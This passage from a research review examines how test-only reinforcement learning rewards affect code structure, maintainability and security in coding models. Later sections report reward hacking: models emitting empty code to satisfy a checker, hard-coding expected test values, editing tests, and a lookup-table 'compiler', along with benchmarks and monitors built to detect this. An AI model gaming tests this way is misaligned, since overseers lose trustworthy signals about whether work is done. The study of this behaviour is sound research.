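These programs did a few lines of arithmetic, so the model had little reason to write a shared function, and they provide only indirect evidence about abstraction.

*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a different explanation of such amplification. It takes models that had learned more than one reasoning pattern and trains them on mixtures of evaluation and inversion problems, in proportions of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. Accuracy became nearly perfect in all three cases, and the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems. The models had learned which pattern suited which problem, and one pattern became common because it suited most of the problems.

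The work did not examine coding style, but it suggests a more hopeful possibility for long projects. A coding model might learn to write plain branches for isolated tasks and still use shared functions where they are needed. Measurements on short tasks would then overstate the damage. However, the model would have to recognise a long project as a different kind of problem, and training only on isolated tasks gives it no practice at that.

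### Fewer routes to a solution

Reinforcement learning could also introduce styles that the starting model never used. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the related question of whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

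The base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2 per cent of a set of held-out mathematics problems with one attempt at each. After 450 steps of GRPO, it solved 28.3 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, training reduced the share solved at least once from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent.

Programming showed the same pattern. The team compared an instruction-tuned Qwen model with CodeR1, a version that other researchers had trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 programming problems. Of about fifty problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model could solve 23. CodeR1 could solve 19 of those and one other. An analysis of two mathematics problems also found that a reinforcement-trained model's solutions were ones to which its base model already assigned high probability.

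The team counted solved problems and did not examine how the programs were written. A model could solve the same problems as before but no longer write its more abstract solutions, or its more repetitive ones. If the finding extends to style, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each structure it could already produce.

That can still matter a great deal, because a user usually sees only one attempt. Suppose the share of solutions with a shared function falls from one in five to one in 500. The model would still produce at least one such solution in 256 attempts about 40 per cent of the time, but hardly any user would see one.

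Researchers disagree about whether the starting model sets a limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which presents training tasks in a planned order, can take a model beyond that limit. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that training with repeated feedback from an environment might produce new strategies. Coding agents are now trained in roughly that way, so results from single written answers may not apply to them.

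It is also unclear whether a KL penalty preserves a model's less common ways of writing code. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the penalty's strength from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some prose solutions from disappearing, at a similar accuracy. When Yue's team added a penalty of 0.001 to a run that had none, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts fell sharply, while the share solved in one attempt changed little.

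### Ability and habit

A model that keeps copying the same calculation may be unable to find a suitable abstraction, or it may be able to find one but rarely do so unless prompted. A better prompt can correct the second problem but is much less likely to correct the first.

*CodeTaste* (2026), a benchmark of large refactorings, can help separate the two. One version of each task gives the agent a detailed description of the refactoring, averaging about 1,900 characters. The open version gives it about 38 characters, which point to an area of the code or a problem with it without giving the solution. An agent that succeeds only with the long description can carry out the refactoring but doesn't choose it on its own.

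The open version also has a mode in which the agent drafts several plans, and an oracle that knows the intended refactoring picks the closest one. If the oracle's choice helps a lot, the agent had thought of the right change but would not have picked it. Even the open version tells the agent to refactor, so it can't show whether an agent asked to fix a bug would tidy the surrounding code unasked.

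Some of the difficulty is a matter of ability. In *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025), models identified the general aim of a refactoring but often carried it out incompletely or incorrectly unless they had explicit rules or steps to follow. Agents also often fail on newer benchmarks that Kadam reviews. A Codex agent completed 39.4 per cent of the compound refactorings in SWE-Refactor, and the best score for removing the 294 code smells planted in SmellBench's software projects was 50.34 per cent. These tests required agents to improve the code, so a habit of leaving code alone can't fully explain their failures.

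Kadam also tested whether asking for quality helps. Four current models each gave one answer per task, with or without an instruction that named the quality to aim for. The instruction added 3.99 to 7.11 maintainability issues per thousand lines on every model, by the analyser's count. Programs also became 9 to 14 per cent longer and contained 0.26 to 0.39 more issues on average, so the increase was not just an effect of counting per line.

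Measures that don't depend on the analyser's list of issues hardly changed. Changes in cognitive complexity, which resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested code, were mostly within the margin of error. A model used as a judge gave higher scores in a few cases, by at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but a second judge did not confirm these increases.

Selecting from several answers worked much better. Kadam sampled four answers per task without the quality instruction, filtered them with the public tests, and kept the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings from a set of analysers.

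| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines, one answer | Issues, best of four | Judge's mark (1–5), one answer | Judge's mark, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 4.30 | 4.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 3.55 | 3.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 3.96 | 4.27 |

The drop in issues is partly due to the selection rule, because the final count includes findings from the analysers used for selection. The judge's marks are more independent, although the judge was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test. Its marks suggest that all four models sometimes write noticeably better code than they typically do, and that simply asking for quality does little to produce it.

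A specific instruction may bring out an ability that a general one does not. The effect of instructions also depends on the setting. In SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, quality guidance made the early code cleaner but did not slow its deterioration. All these experiments use finished models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning weakened a good habit or the model never had it.

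### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the structure of code written by the base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained checkpoints of one model, though much of the material for such a comparison exists. *ACECODER* (2025) describes training with a binary pass-rate reward, including a run that starts directly from the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but evaluates the results on benchmarks that score programs by tests. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) measures maintainability but also rewards it, so it can't show the effect of rewarding test results alone.

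The least expensive experiment would reuse existing pairs of models, such as CodeR1 and the model it was trained from. Researchers could sample many programs from both models, keep the tasks that both can solve, and compare the passing programs for repeated code, long chains of branches and unnecessary exception handlers. This comparison would be limited because a contest problem often needs only one short function, which leaves little to abstract.

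A better experiment would use tasks set in an existing project, where a suitable helper function already exists or the same rule applies in several places. The prompt would contain all the necessary files, so that even the base model could be tested by having it continue one of them. The experiment would mainly measure how often passing programs use the helper and how often they copy the logic. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in helper use from 50 to 45 per cent would take about 1,600 independent programs from each checkpoint. A single separate agent could then attempt a follow-on task on each program.

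Researchers could also measure the preference directly by giving each checkpoint the same request and recording the probability it assigns to the branching and table versions of the price calculator. Length and wording also affect these probabilities, so the test would need many pairs of programs, and the change between checkpoints would be more informative than the value at any one. Repeating the sampling with an explicit instruction to reuse existing functions would help separate habit from ability. If reuse fell only without the instruction, training would have changed a habit, but if it also fell with the instruction, the model would probably have lost some of the ability.

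Researchers could test whether the reward favours one style or amplifies whichever is already common by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one towards shared functions and the other towards repeated branches, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. If the reward favours branches, both copies should move towards them. If training mainly amplifies each copy's existing style, the copies should move further apart. If neither moves much, any repetitive code in the finished model probably comes from pretraining or instruction tuning.

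## Training experiments that change the reward

A few teams have trained copies of one model on different rewards and compared the programs the copies write, usually to show that adding a quality score to the reward improves the code. Their control runs, which rewarded only correctness, are more relevant here.

### One reward, two results

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* has the fullest set of comparisons. It describes REAL, a method the team tried on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The team used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a forerunner of GRPO that usually estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. They trained three copies of each model, rewarding one for the share of tests its program passed, another for a clean result from a defect checker, and the third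 for a mixture of the two.

The defect checker for algorithmic problems was MyPy, which checks the types in Python code, such as whether a function that needs a number might receive text. For database tasks, the team wrote its own check for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker type database commands into an ordinary input field. The table gives the share of programs on held-out tasks in which the checker found no defects.

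| Model | Check | Before training | Tests only | Quality only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | MyPy | 21.8% | 17.3% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| 3B | MyPy | 14.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| 7B | MyPy | 15.8% | 15.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| 0.5B | SQL injection | 54.1% | 4.7% | 100% | 89.4% |
| 3B | SQL injection | 45.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B | SQL injection | 88.2% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |

Under the test-only reward, the MyPy results of the two larger models barely changed. Out of 519 programs, the 3B model wrote three more that passed MyPy than before and the 7B model four fewer, both well within sampling error. The 0.5B model wrote 23 fewer, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. But the published rates for passing both the tests and MyPy show that this whole drop was among programs that failed their tests. Among the 0.5B model's programs that passed their tests, the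 share that also passed MyPy rose slightly, from 26 of 102 to 39 of 130.

The results were very different on the database tasks, where the number of the 7B model's 85 programs that were free of injection flaws fell from 75 before training to 5 afterwards. The number that passed their tests rose from 55 to 74. Among the programs that passed, those free of injection flaws fell from 50 of 55 to 3 of 74.

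The likeliest reason for the difference is that type annotations can't affect a test result and the way a program builds a query can. Python ignores annotations when it runs a program, so an annotated function and a bare one pass exactly the same tests, and a reward that is silent about a habit need not erode it. The two usual ways of building a query look like this:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT name FROM items WHERE price < {limit}")
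cur.execute("SELECT name FROM items WHERE price < ?", (limit,))
```

The first line pastes the user's input into the command, while the second passes it separately, so the database never treats it as a command. Both return the same items on ordinary test inputs. But the safe form has more ways to go wrong, because the question marks must match the list of values in number and order, and they can't stand for a column name. If those mistakes make even a few more tests fail, pasting earns a higher reward.

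The published totals don't confirm this. Before training, 50 of the 7B model's 75 safe programs passed their tests, as did 5 of its 10 unsafe ones, so pasting had no visible advantage. But ten programs are too few to settle the question, and the totals mix easy and hard tasks. Chance is also a poor explanation. If the reward made no difference and training drifted until one form took over, each form's probability of taking over would equal its starting share. Assuming independent runs, the unsafe form would then have taken over at all three model sizes about 3 per cent of the time. Sinha and colleagues' analysis predicts that when outcomes are equally rewarded, training amplifies the more common one, which would have made the 7B model safer.

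Results on a third set of tasks, covering a wider range of security weaknesses, fell between those on the other two. The share of programs with no detected weakness dropped from 36 to 14 per cent for the smallest model, but only from 39 to 35 per cent for the largest. Among the largest model's working programs, the share stayed at 37 per cent.

So the same kind of reward left one property unchanged and nearly eliminated another, and neither property is abstraction. MyPy mostly checks types. The paper's example is a temperature converter with a separate branch for each pair of scales, much like the branching price calculator. MyPy reports a missing return type and arithmetic on a value declared as text, but it doesn't report the branches. It would reject both versions of the price calculator as written because they lack annotations. With annotations, the table version passes. The branching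 version still gets one error, because it returns no value for an unknown country. If the programmer adds a final line that raises an error, it passes with all its branches still in place.

Abstraction could behave like either property. In a short contest problem, a shared function rarely changes whether the program passes, so test-only training should leave abstraction roughly unchanged, as it did the annotations. In a large project, where refactoring can break a working patch, the reward could drive out shared functions, as it did the safe queries. The experiment used short, self-contained tasks, so it can't show whether training reduces abstraction in large projects.

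### Adding a quality score

The mixed reward did not reduce correctness on the algorithmic problems. At 7B, the test-only model and the mixed model each solved 66.7 per cent of them, and 92.3 per cent of the mixed model's programs passed MyPy. At 0.5B, the mixed model solved more, 30.6 per cent compared with 25.0. On the wider security tasks, the mixed reward lowered the share passing the tests. The drop was largest in the smallest model, where the share was 59 per cent instead of 73.

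Other ways of getting typed code worked less well than the mixed reward. Prompting the untrained 7B model to write maintainable code raised the share of its code that passed MyPy from 15.8 to only 23.1 per cent. Training it to imitate clean solutions raised the share to 86.9 per cent, but the model then solved fewer problems than before. The gap between the results of prompting and the mixed reward suggests that the model could already write typed code but seldom did.

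Robeyns and Aitchison used a much broader quality score. Their analyser looks for high cyclomatic complexity, unused code, too many arguments or branches, poor names, overly broad exception handlers and many other faults. It gives each finding a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, adds the weights to a total $W$, and sets the score at

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}.$$

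A program with no findings scores 1, one with a single remark scores 0.67, and one with a critical fault scores 0.09, so the first finding lowers the score far more than the twentieth. The total for the findings isn't divided by the program's length, which favours short code.

The researchers trained three small models by GRPO, with and without a code-quality score in the reward. They used 200 synthetic Python problems because standard benchmark problems were too simple to separate good code from bad. On held-out problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the quality score averaged 0.88 for quality, compared with 0.77 for the control, and passed more tests. A Llama model of the same size averaged 0.89 with the quality score and 0.86 without it.

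Experienced annotators then compared pairs of programs from the two Qwen models without knowing which was which, and preferred the quality-trained model's program in 125 of 159 pairs. Their preferences are better evidence than the score, because the training didn't reward their opinion. However, they judged single snippets by reading them and didn't have to change the code. The quality-trained model also passed more tests, which may have influenced their choices.

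In one published pair of programs, the task was to add up the entries of a list at Fibonacci positions. The control model's program collects only positions inside the list but still wraps each lookup in a handler for positions outside it, which can never run. The quality-trained model's program has no handler, declares its types and leaves out the control's unused import. The control's program is a clear case of defensive code from a model trained without a quality reward, but it is a single example that the researchers picked. Both models were trained, so the example also doesn't show that training introduced the habit.

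### How models game a quality reward

Models can game a static measure as easily as a weak test. In early experiments for REAL with a quality-only reward, the model learned to submit programs that were empty or contained only comments, in which the checker found no faults. In a milder case, shown in the table above, the quality-only 0.5B model passed MyPy on 99.8 per cent of the algorithmic problems but solved 4.4 per cent of them, down from 19.7 per cent before training. The larger models lost only about three percentage points of correctness, perhaps because they could satisfy MyPy while still attempting the problem.

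Adding a correctness term weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Robeyns and Aitchison weighted quality at 0.5, correctness at 0.3 and formatting at 0.2. A program that fails every test but has no findings earns 0.70, while one that passes every test and has one medium-severity finding earns 0.64. A model that rarely passes the tests can therefore gain more by writing clean code that fails than by learning to solve the problems. This may have happened to the smallest of the three models, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose quality score rose from 0.79 to 0.86 while its correctness score fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

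Developers can close this gap by rewarding quality only when the code works, so that an empty program gets no reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends this condition for secondary goals and describes one method, Posterior-GRPO, that applies it to a score of the model's reasoning. A model can still game the quality measure with working code, for example by splitting a long function into arbitrary pieces to lower its complexity score.

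Tools used outside training have the same weakness. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index, and a user study in which reviewers rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that had satisfied a code analyser. Most studies would miss such problems, because only 15 of the 124 studies of training techniques in the review measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

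Kadam's own experiment tests whether gains from training extend beyond what the analyser measures. Kadam fine-tuned two Gemma 4 models in three ways: on clean, working solutions; on pairs of working solutions with the cleaner one preferred; and by GRPO, rewarding only programs that passed their tests and had no analyser findings. The fine-tuned and original models used the same best-of-four selection, so any difference between them came from the training.

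| Measure | 31B, best of four | 31B, with RL | 26B, best of four | 26B, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
| Judge's mark (1–5) | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the issues that remained after sampling. Complexity fell, but within the margin of error. The judge's score rose for both models, but only the smaller model's rise exceeded the margin of error. Human raters scored the reinforcement-trained models 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.26. Across complexity, the judge's score and two security tests, reinforcement learning beat plain sampling in one of eight comparisons. The other two kinds of training did no better.

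Training on a static measure thus mostly taught the models to satisfy that measure. The 92 per cent in the REAL experiment should be treated with the same caution, since the team evaluated its models with the checker that had supplied the reward. Kadam's experiment can't show whether test-only training does harm, because none of its runs rewarded test results alone. It does weaken the inference that if a quality reward reduces linter warnings, the lack of that reward was why the code was hard to maintain.

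### Rewards for speed

Running time is a useful comparison because a computer can measure it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on contest problems with rewards for correctness and speed, and compared them with models trained on correctness alone. Their measure counts a program only if it is correct and ranks among the fastest human submissions. With the cut-off at the fastest half, CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 30.7 per cent after correctness-only training and 50.4 per cent with the best speed reward. With the cut-off at the fastest 30 per cent, it scored 13.7 and 30.9 per cent. Correctness regardless of speed stayed about the same.

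Programs from the correctness-only run could therefore have been much faster. These figures compare two trained models, so they don't show that correctness-only training made programs slower than they were before training.

Adding running time to the reward hardly worked. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small disturbances on the machine could decide which program looked faster. When the team timed unchanged code again on the training machines, its rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They had to generate larger test inputs, run the code on separate machines and recalibrate the timings before the model learned much from the reward. They also describe an earlier system, Afterburner, whose reward summed scores for format, correctness and efficiency. It made code faster overall, but the share of its solutions slower than every human one rose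 from 0.33 to 7.33 per cent.

Speed is a much easier target than maintainability because it can be measured by timing the program. If a crude speed reward fails because of noise, a crude maintainability reward could fail for the same reason. That failure would not show that training can't affect the code's maintainability.

### Rewarding resemblance to the human patch

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) left tests out of the reward. They collected bug fixes that developers had merged into public projects, then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps to write a patch from the bug report and the relevant files. The reward was the text similarity between the model's patch and the developers' patch, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer was badly formatted.

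This reward can give different scores to two patches that both work. If the developers reused an existing function and the model copied its contents instead, the model's patch will usually match theirs less closely. Merged patches have generally satisfied a maintainer, so the reward brings some of the maintainers' judgment into training, along with their bad habits, without anyone having to define quality.

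Text similarity is a crude guide to whether a patch is right. Suppose the developers add Spain to the price calculator's table with the entry `"ES": 0.21`. If a model writes `"ES": 0.12`, the calculator charges the wrong tax, but the entry scores 90 per cent on the similarity formula. A correct fix written differently could score far lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well. When they rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero because real patches vary so much.

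Even so, the model became much better at fixing bugs. Given the right files and one attempt per bug, it solved 34.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs from real projects. The starting model solved 16.6 per cent with a vote over 20 attempts, and a copy trained by imitation solved 29.6 per cent. Rewarding human-like structure therefore need not make code less correct than it would be without reinforcement learning.

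The team evaluated the patches by tests, and the main comparison has no copy of the model trained on test results. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a similarity reward produces more reuse and less duplication than a test reward, which is the most relevant question here. Researchers could test this because the training data include both the merged patches and the surrounding files. They could train one copy on each reward, using bugs that have both tests and a human patch, and count how often each copy calls an existing function where the developers did. They would have to use bugs from other projects for the count, because the similarity reward directly encourages matching the developers on the training bugs.

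### What two companies report

Companies that train coding agents have made the causal claim more plainly than researchers have. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced a model called SWE-1.5 in October 2025. Teo, Jha and colleagues wrote in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that models rewarded only by checks such as unit tests have no incentive to write high-quality code. They said the result is "AI slop", meaning overly verbose code with too many try-catch blocks (exception handlers). They run such training themselves, and their complaint is the same as Karpathy's.

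To address this, Cognition graded each attempt in up to three ways. Ordinary tests checked correctness, rubrics covered code quality and approach, and an agent with a web browser tried out the finished product. Human experts also tried to cheat the graders, and Cognition closed the gaps they found. According to its product announcement, the model's output is less verbose and has fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks.

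Teo and colleagues did not publish an ablation, a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the quality rubrics, so their account doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of new tasks, a new harness and a different starting model. They also didn't report how many exception handlers the model wrote before and after training. They were in a position to know how the training affected the model, but they were also selling it. They described the training as fairly small in scale and expected stronger effects on code quality in later models.

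Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company's next model improved steadily with longer training on many more tasks, but that it overthought and checked its own work excessively when Cognition's staff used it. These habits don't show in the finished patch, though they resemble defensive code in spending effort on unlikely failures. Cognition's *Research* page also lists a later benchmark, FrontierCode, designed to test whether models can write code that is good as well as correct.

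Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a reward that targets abstraction much more directly. Cosine, which sells a coding agent, trained its model Lumen Outpost from the open model Kimi K2.6. It deducted reward for needless branching and nesting, for new logic where the project already had a suitable function, for dead code, and for departures from the project's conventions. It added reward for small patches and for reusing existing abstractions. The graders saw the surrounding code, since a function can look fine alone and still duplicate one in another file.

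Merging several copies of a calculation into one function takes a larger patch than calling an existing copy, so the reward for small patches favours calling the copy. A model trained this way might stop adding duplicate code but never remove the duplicates already there.

Cosine reports that the model scored 5.6 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.6 on Slop-Bench, the company's own benchmark, a relative gain of about 28 per cent. That implies a rise from roughly 20 to 26 per cent. Kimi K2.6 is the starting model, so the gain combines the effect of the penalties with that of further training on coding tasks. Cosine does not report training a copy on the same tasks with tests alone, which would have shown how much the penalties contributed and whether test-only training raised or lowered the score. Its claim that copying a function is the easiest way to pass a test agrees with the theory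 of refactoring risk, but Cosine offers it as an observation, without measurements.

### Rewarding later changes

Static scores, rubrics and similarity to a human patch are proxies for what happens when somebody next changes the code, but a reward could depend on that outcome directly. *Self-Optimizing Agentic Systems*, a white paper on a personal website, proposes rewarding an agent for code that is still in place after 21 days. It suggests extra reward signals to use during the wait.

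How long code survives is a doubtful measure of its maintainability. Code may last because it is well designed, but also because nobody uses it or dares to change it. Good modular code can disappear early because it was easy to replace. People and agents also change code for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a new product plan.

A faster method would have a second agent attempt a follow-on task as soon as the first agent submits its patch, and count the result toward the first agent's reward. This would add at least one agent run per patch, so training would need considerably more compute, and each result would be noisy. If better structure raised the second agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 390 runs on each design. Training could average out this noise over many tasks, as it can with any small advantage.

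If the first agent could predict the follow-on task, it could prepare its code for that one change and neglect others, so the trainer would have to draw the task from a wide range after the agent finished its patch. The trainer would also need to give the second agent the same task on a reference solution, to tell whether it struggled because the first agent's code was badly structured or because the task was hard anyway.

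## Special-cased solutions and the gaming of tests

The training experiments do not settle whether a test-only reward makes working code worse. There is clearer evidence that optimizing for tests can produce code that passes them without really working. Developers have seen models learn to write such code during reinforcement learning, and older code-repair tools produced it without a language model.

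### Three fixes for February

Suppose a calendar program always gives February 28 days, even in leap years. The tests check 2023 and 2024. An agent could pass them with any of these functions:

```python
def feb_hardcoded(year):
    return 29 if year == 2024 else 28

def feb_narrow(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

def feb_repeated(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return 29
    elif year % 100 == 0:
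        return 28
    elif year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    else:
        return 28
```

`feb_hardcoded` stores the answer for an input that appears in the tests, which is called hard-coding. `feb_narrow` applies a real rule but misses the exception that century years, such as 1900, are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Hard-coding and narrow fixes are both special-casing. `feb_repeated` is right for every year, but if the project already has a function, `is_leap`, that contains the same rule, the agent has rewritten the rule when it could have called the function.

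| Function | 2023 | 2024 | 2028 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| `feb_hardcoded` | 28 | 29 | 28 (wrong) | 28 |
| `feb_narrow` | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 (wrong) |
| `feb_repeated` | 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 |

A hidden test for 2028 catches the hard-coded version and one for 1900 catches the narrow version, but no test year catches the repeated rule. The repeated rule causes trouble only when somebody has to change it, as with the copied branches in the price calculator.

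Hard-coding is fairly good evidence that the agent was trying to pass the tests rather than solve the task. But people also write code that is too narrow by honest mistake, so a failed hidden test doesn't by itself show that a model gamed the visible ones.

### Program repair before language models

Automated program repair tools had the same problem in the 2010s. GenProg, one of the best known, made many small edits to a faulty program, either deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the program. It kept the versions that did better on the program's tests and recombined them until one passed every test. GenProg therefore selected for passing tests, as a per-task outcome reward does, although it learned nothing from one bug to the next.

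GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 faults. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that the reported patches included correct ones for only 2 of these faults. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches even gave the right outputs on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program finished without an error code, and such tests could also encourage defensive code.

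Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early. Some of the deletions opened security holes. The researchers also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 faults, compared with 18 for GenProg, but its patches were correct for only 3 faults.

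An earlier experiment had found that developers could maintain a sample of GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches deleted functionality. Code that does less is easier to maintain, so comparing maintainability is misleading unless both versions are first shown to work.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how narrow such patches were, using 998 faulty programs that students had written for six assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a reference solution. When GenProg used the instructor's tests to find a patch, the median patch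 passed 75 per cent of the other suite. Patches found with only part of the instructor's suite did worse.

The students' own fixes also overfitted, fitting the tests the students had worked against better than the assignment itself. The tools did no worse than the students. A model could therefore have learned partly from human code to write narrow fixes to pass tests.

When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed each of GenProg's wrong patches and ran the tool again, it found no patches. Few of the correct fixes were among the edits GenProg could make, and its search may have been too weak to find those few. A language model can write a much wider range of programs, but on hard tasks it can also fail to find a correct one. A stricter test removes the reward for a special-cased solution, but the model learns a general solution only if it sometimes finds one.

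### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes special-casing. When Claude worked as a coding agent, it occasionally returned the values that the tests expected instead of solving the problem, and sometimes edited the tests to match its output. It typically turned to special cases after several general solutions had failed, and often added a comment disclosing what it had done.

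Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This is unusually direct evidence about the cause, because Anthropic ran the training and its automated classifiers had found the pattern in the training transcripts. But the card gives no rate and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says the behaviour was so infrequent in normal use that user testing had missed it. Changes to the training reduced it further, and Anthropic advised developers who still saw it to ask explicitly for general solutions.

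The next system card distinguished hard-coding from special-casing, which it used in the narrower sense of writing solutions that are not general enough, according to a passage quoted on the Lean community forum (2025). Anthropic also began to publish rates from coding tasks with no legitimate solution. The first published numbers for these tasks were wrong, and the company later corrected them, according to the changelog of the Claude 4 card (Anthropic, 2025).

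*Reward Hacking*, a set of outside notes on the card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives later rates for impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of the time without an instruction not to, and 20.0 per cent with one. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0 per cent of the time without the instruction and 37.5 per cent with it. All four figures are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts per condition. In that case, the two models' results without the instruction would differ by only three attempts.

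The rates describe what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, a situation that is rare in ordinary work. They also count every kind of hack, including those that leave no special cases in the code.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made tasks from two public benchmarks impossible by changing some of the tests to contradict the written description. For the February function, the changed test might expect 30 days in 2024. In a "one-off" task, the changed test replaces the original. In a "conflicting" task, both remain, so no consistent function can pass both. Agents were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated. An agent's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passes.

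GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which involve whole projects, and on 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It cheated on 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more often, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Only part of this cheating produced narrow code. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheating attempts. This leaves the project with a false test, but the function may still be general. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that gave different answers to repeated calls. On the one-off tasks, they mostly wrote special cases.

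The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. On conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt, but 1 per cent under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. The change did not significantly affect its score on the original problems. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from more than 85 to 33 per cent. Instructions could therefore prevent most of the special-casing on these problems. The prompt mattered much less on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 per cent.

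Gaming of the tests also fell when Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the task by asking for a human. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average rate from 33 to 38 per cent, which agrees with Anthropic's observation that special-casing follows repeated failure.

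An agent can write a branch for a test input only if it knows or can guess the input. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and kept most of the performance on the original tasks, but still allowed special-casing.

All these models had finished training, so the experiment can't show how much of the cheating came from reinforcement learning. A capable model might cheat more because training rewarded it for cheating, or because it is better at finding loopholes.

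*SpecBench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent can solve honestly. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, while held-out tests check the features in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the held-out ones, and they were larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* uses the gap as a measure of reward hacking, although ordinary bugs in how features interact would also widen it. One agent was clearly gaming the tests, since its "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

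### Better tests and closer monitoring

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues studied how better tests affect training. About 4,000 of the contest problems in their collection had five tests or fewer. Their system used a language model to write programs that generate valid inputs, then ran a known correct solution to get the outputs, giving each problem at least 16 tests. Models trained with GRPO on the new tests scored 3 to 5 per cent higher than the baseline on three programming benchmarks, so more of their code evidently worked on inputs outside the training tests. The team did not count special cases or examine the structure of the programs.

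The largest reported reduction in hacking comes from *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team. The team trained Qwen-Turbo on software bugs with and without a monitor. The monitor read the record of each attempt, including its commands, network access and opened files, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The table averages results over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
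|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

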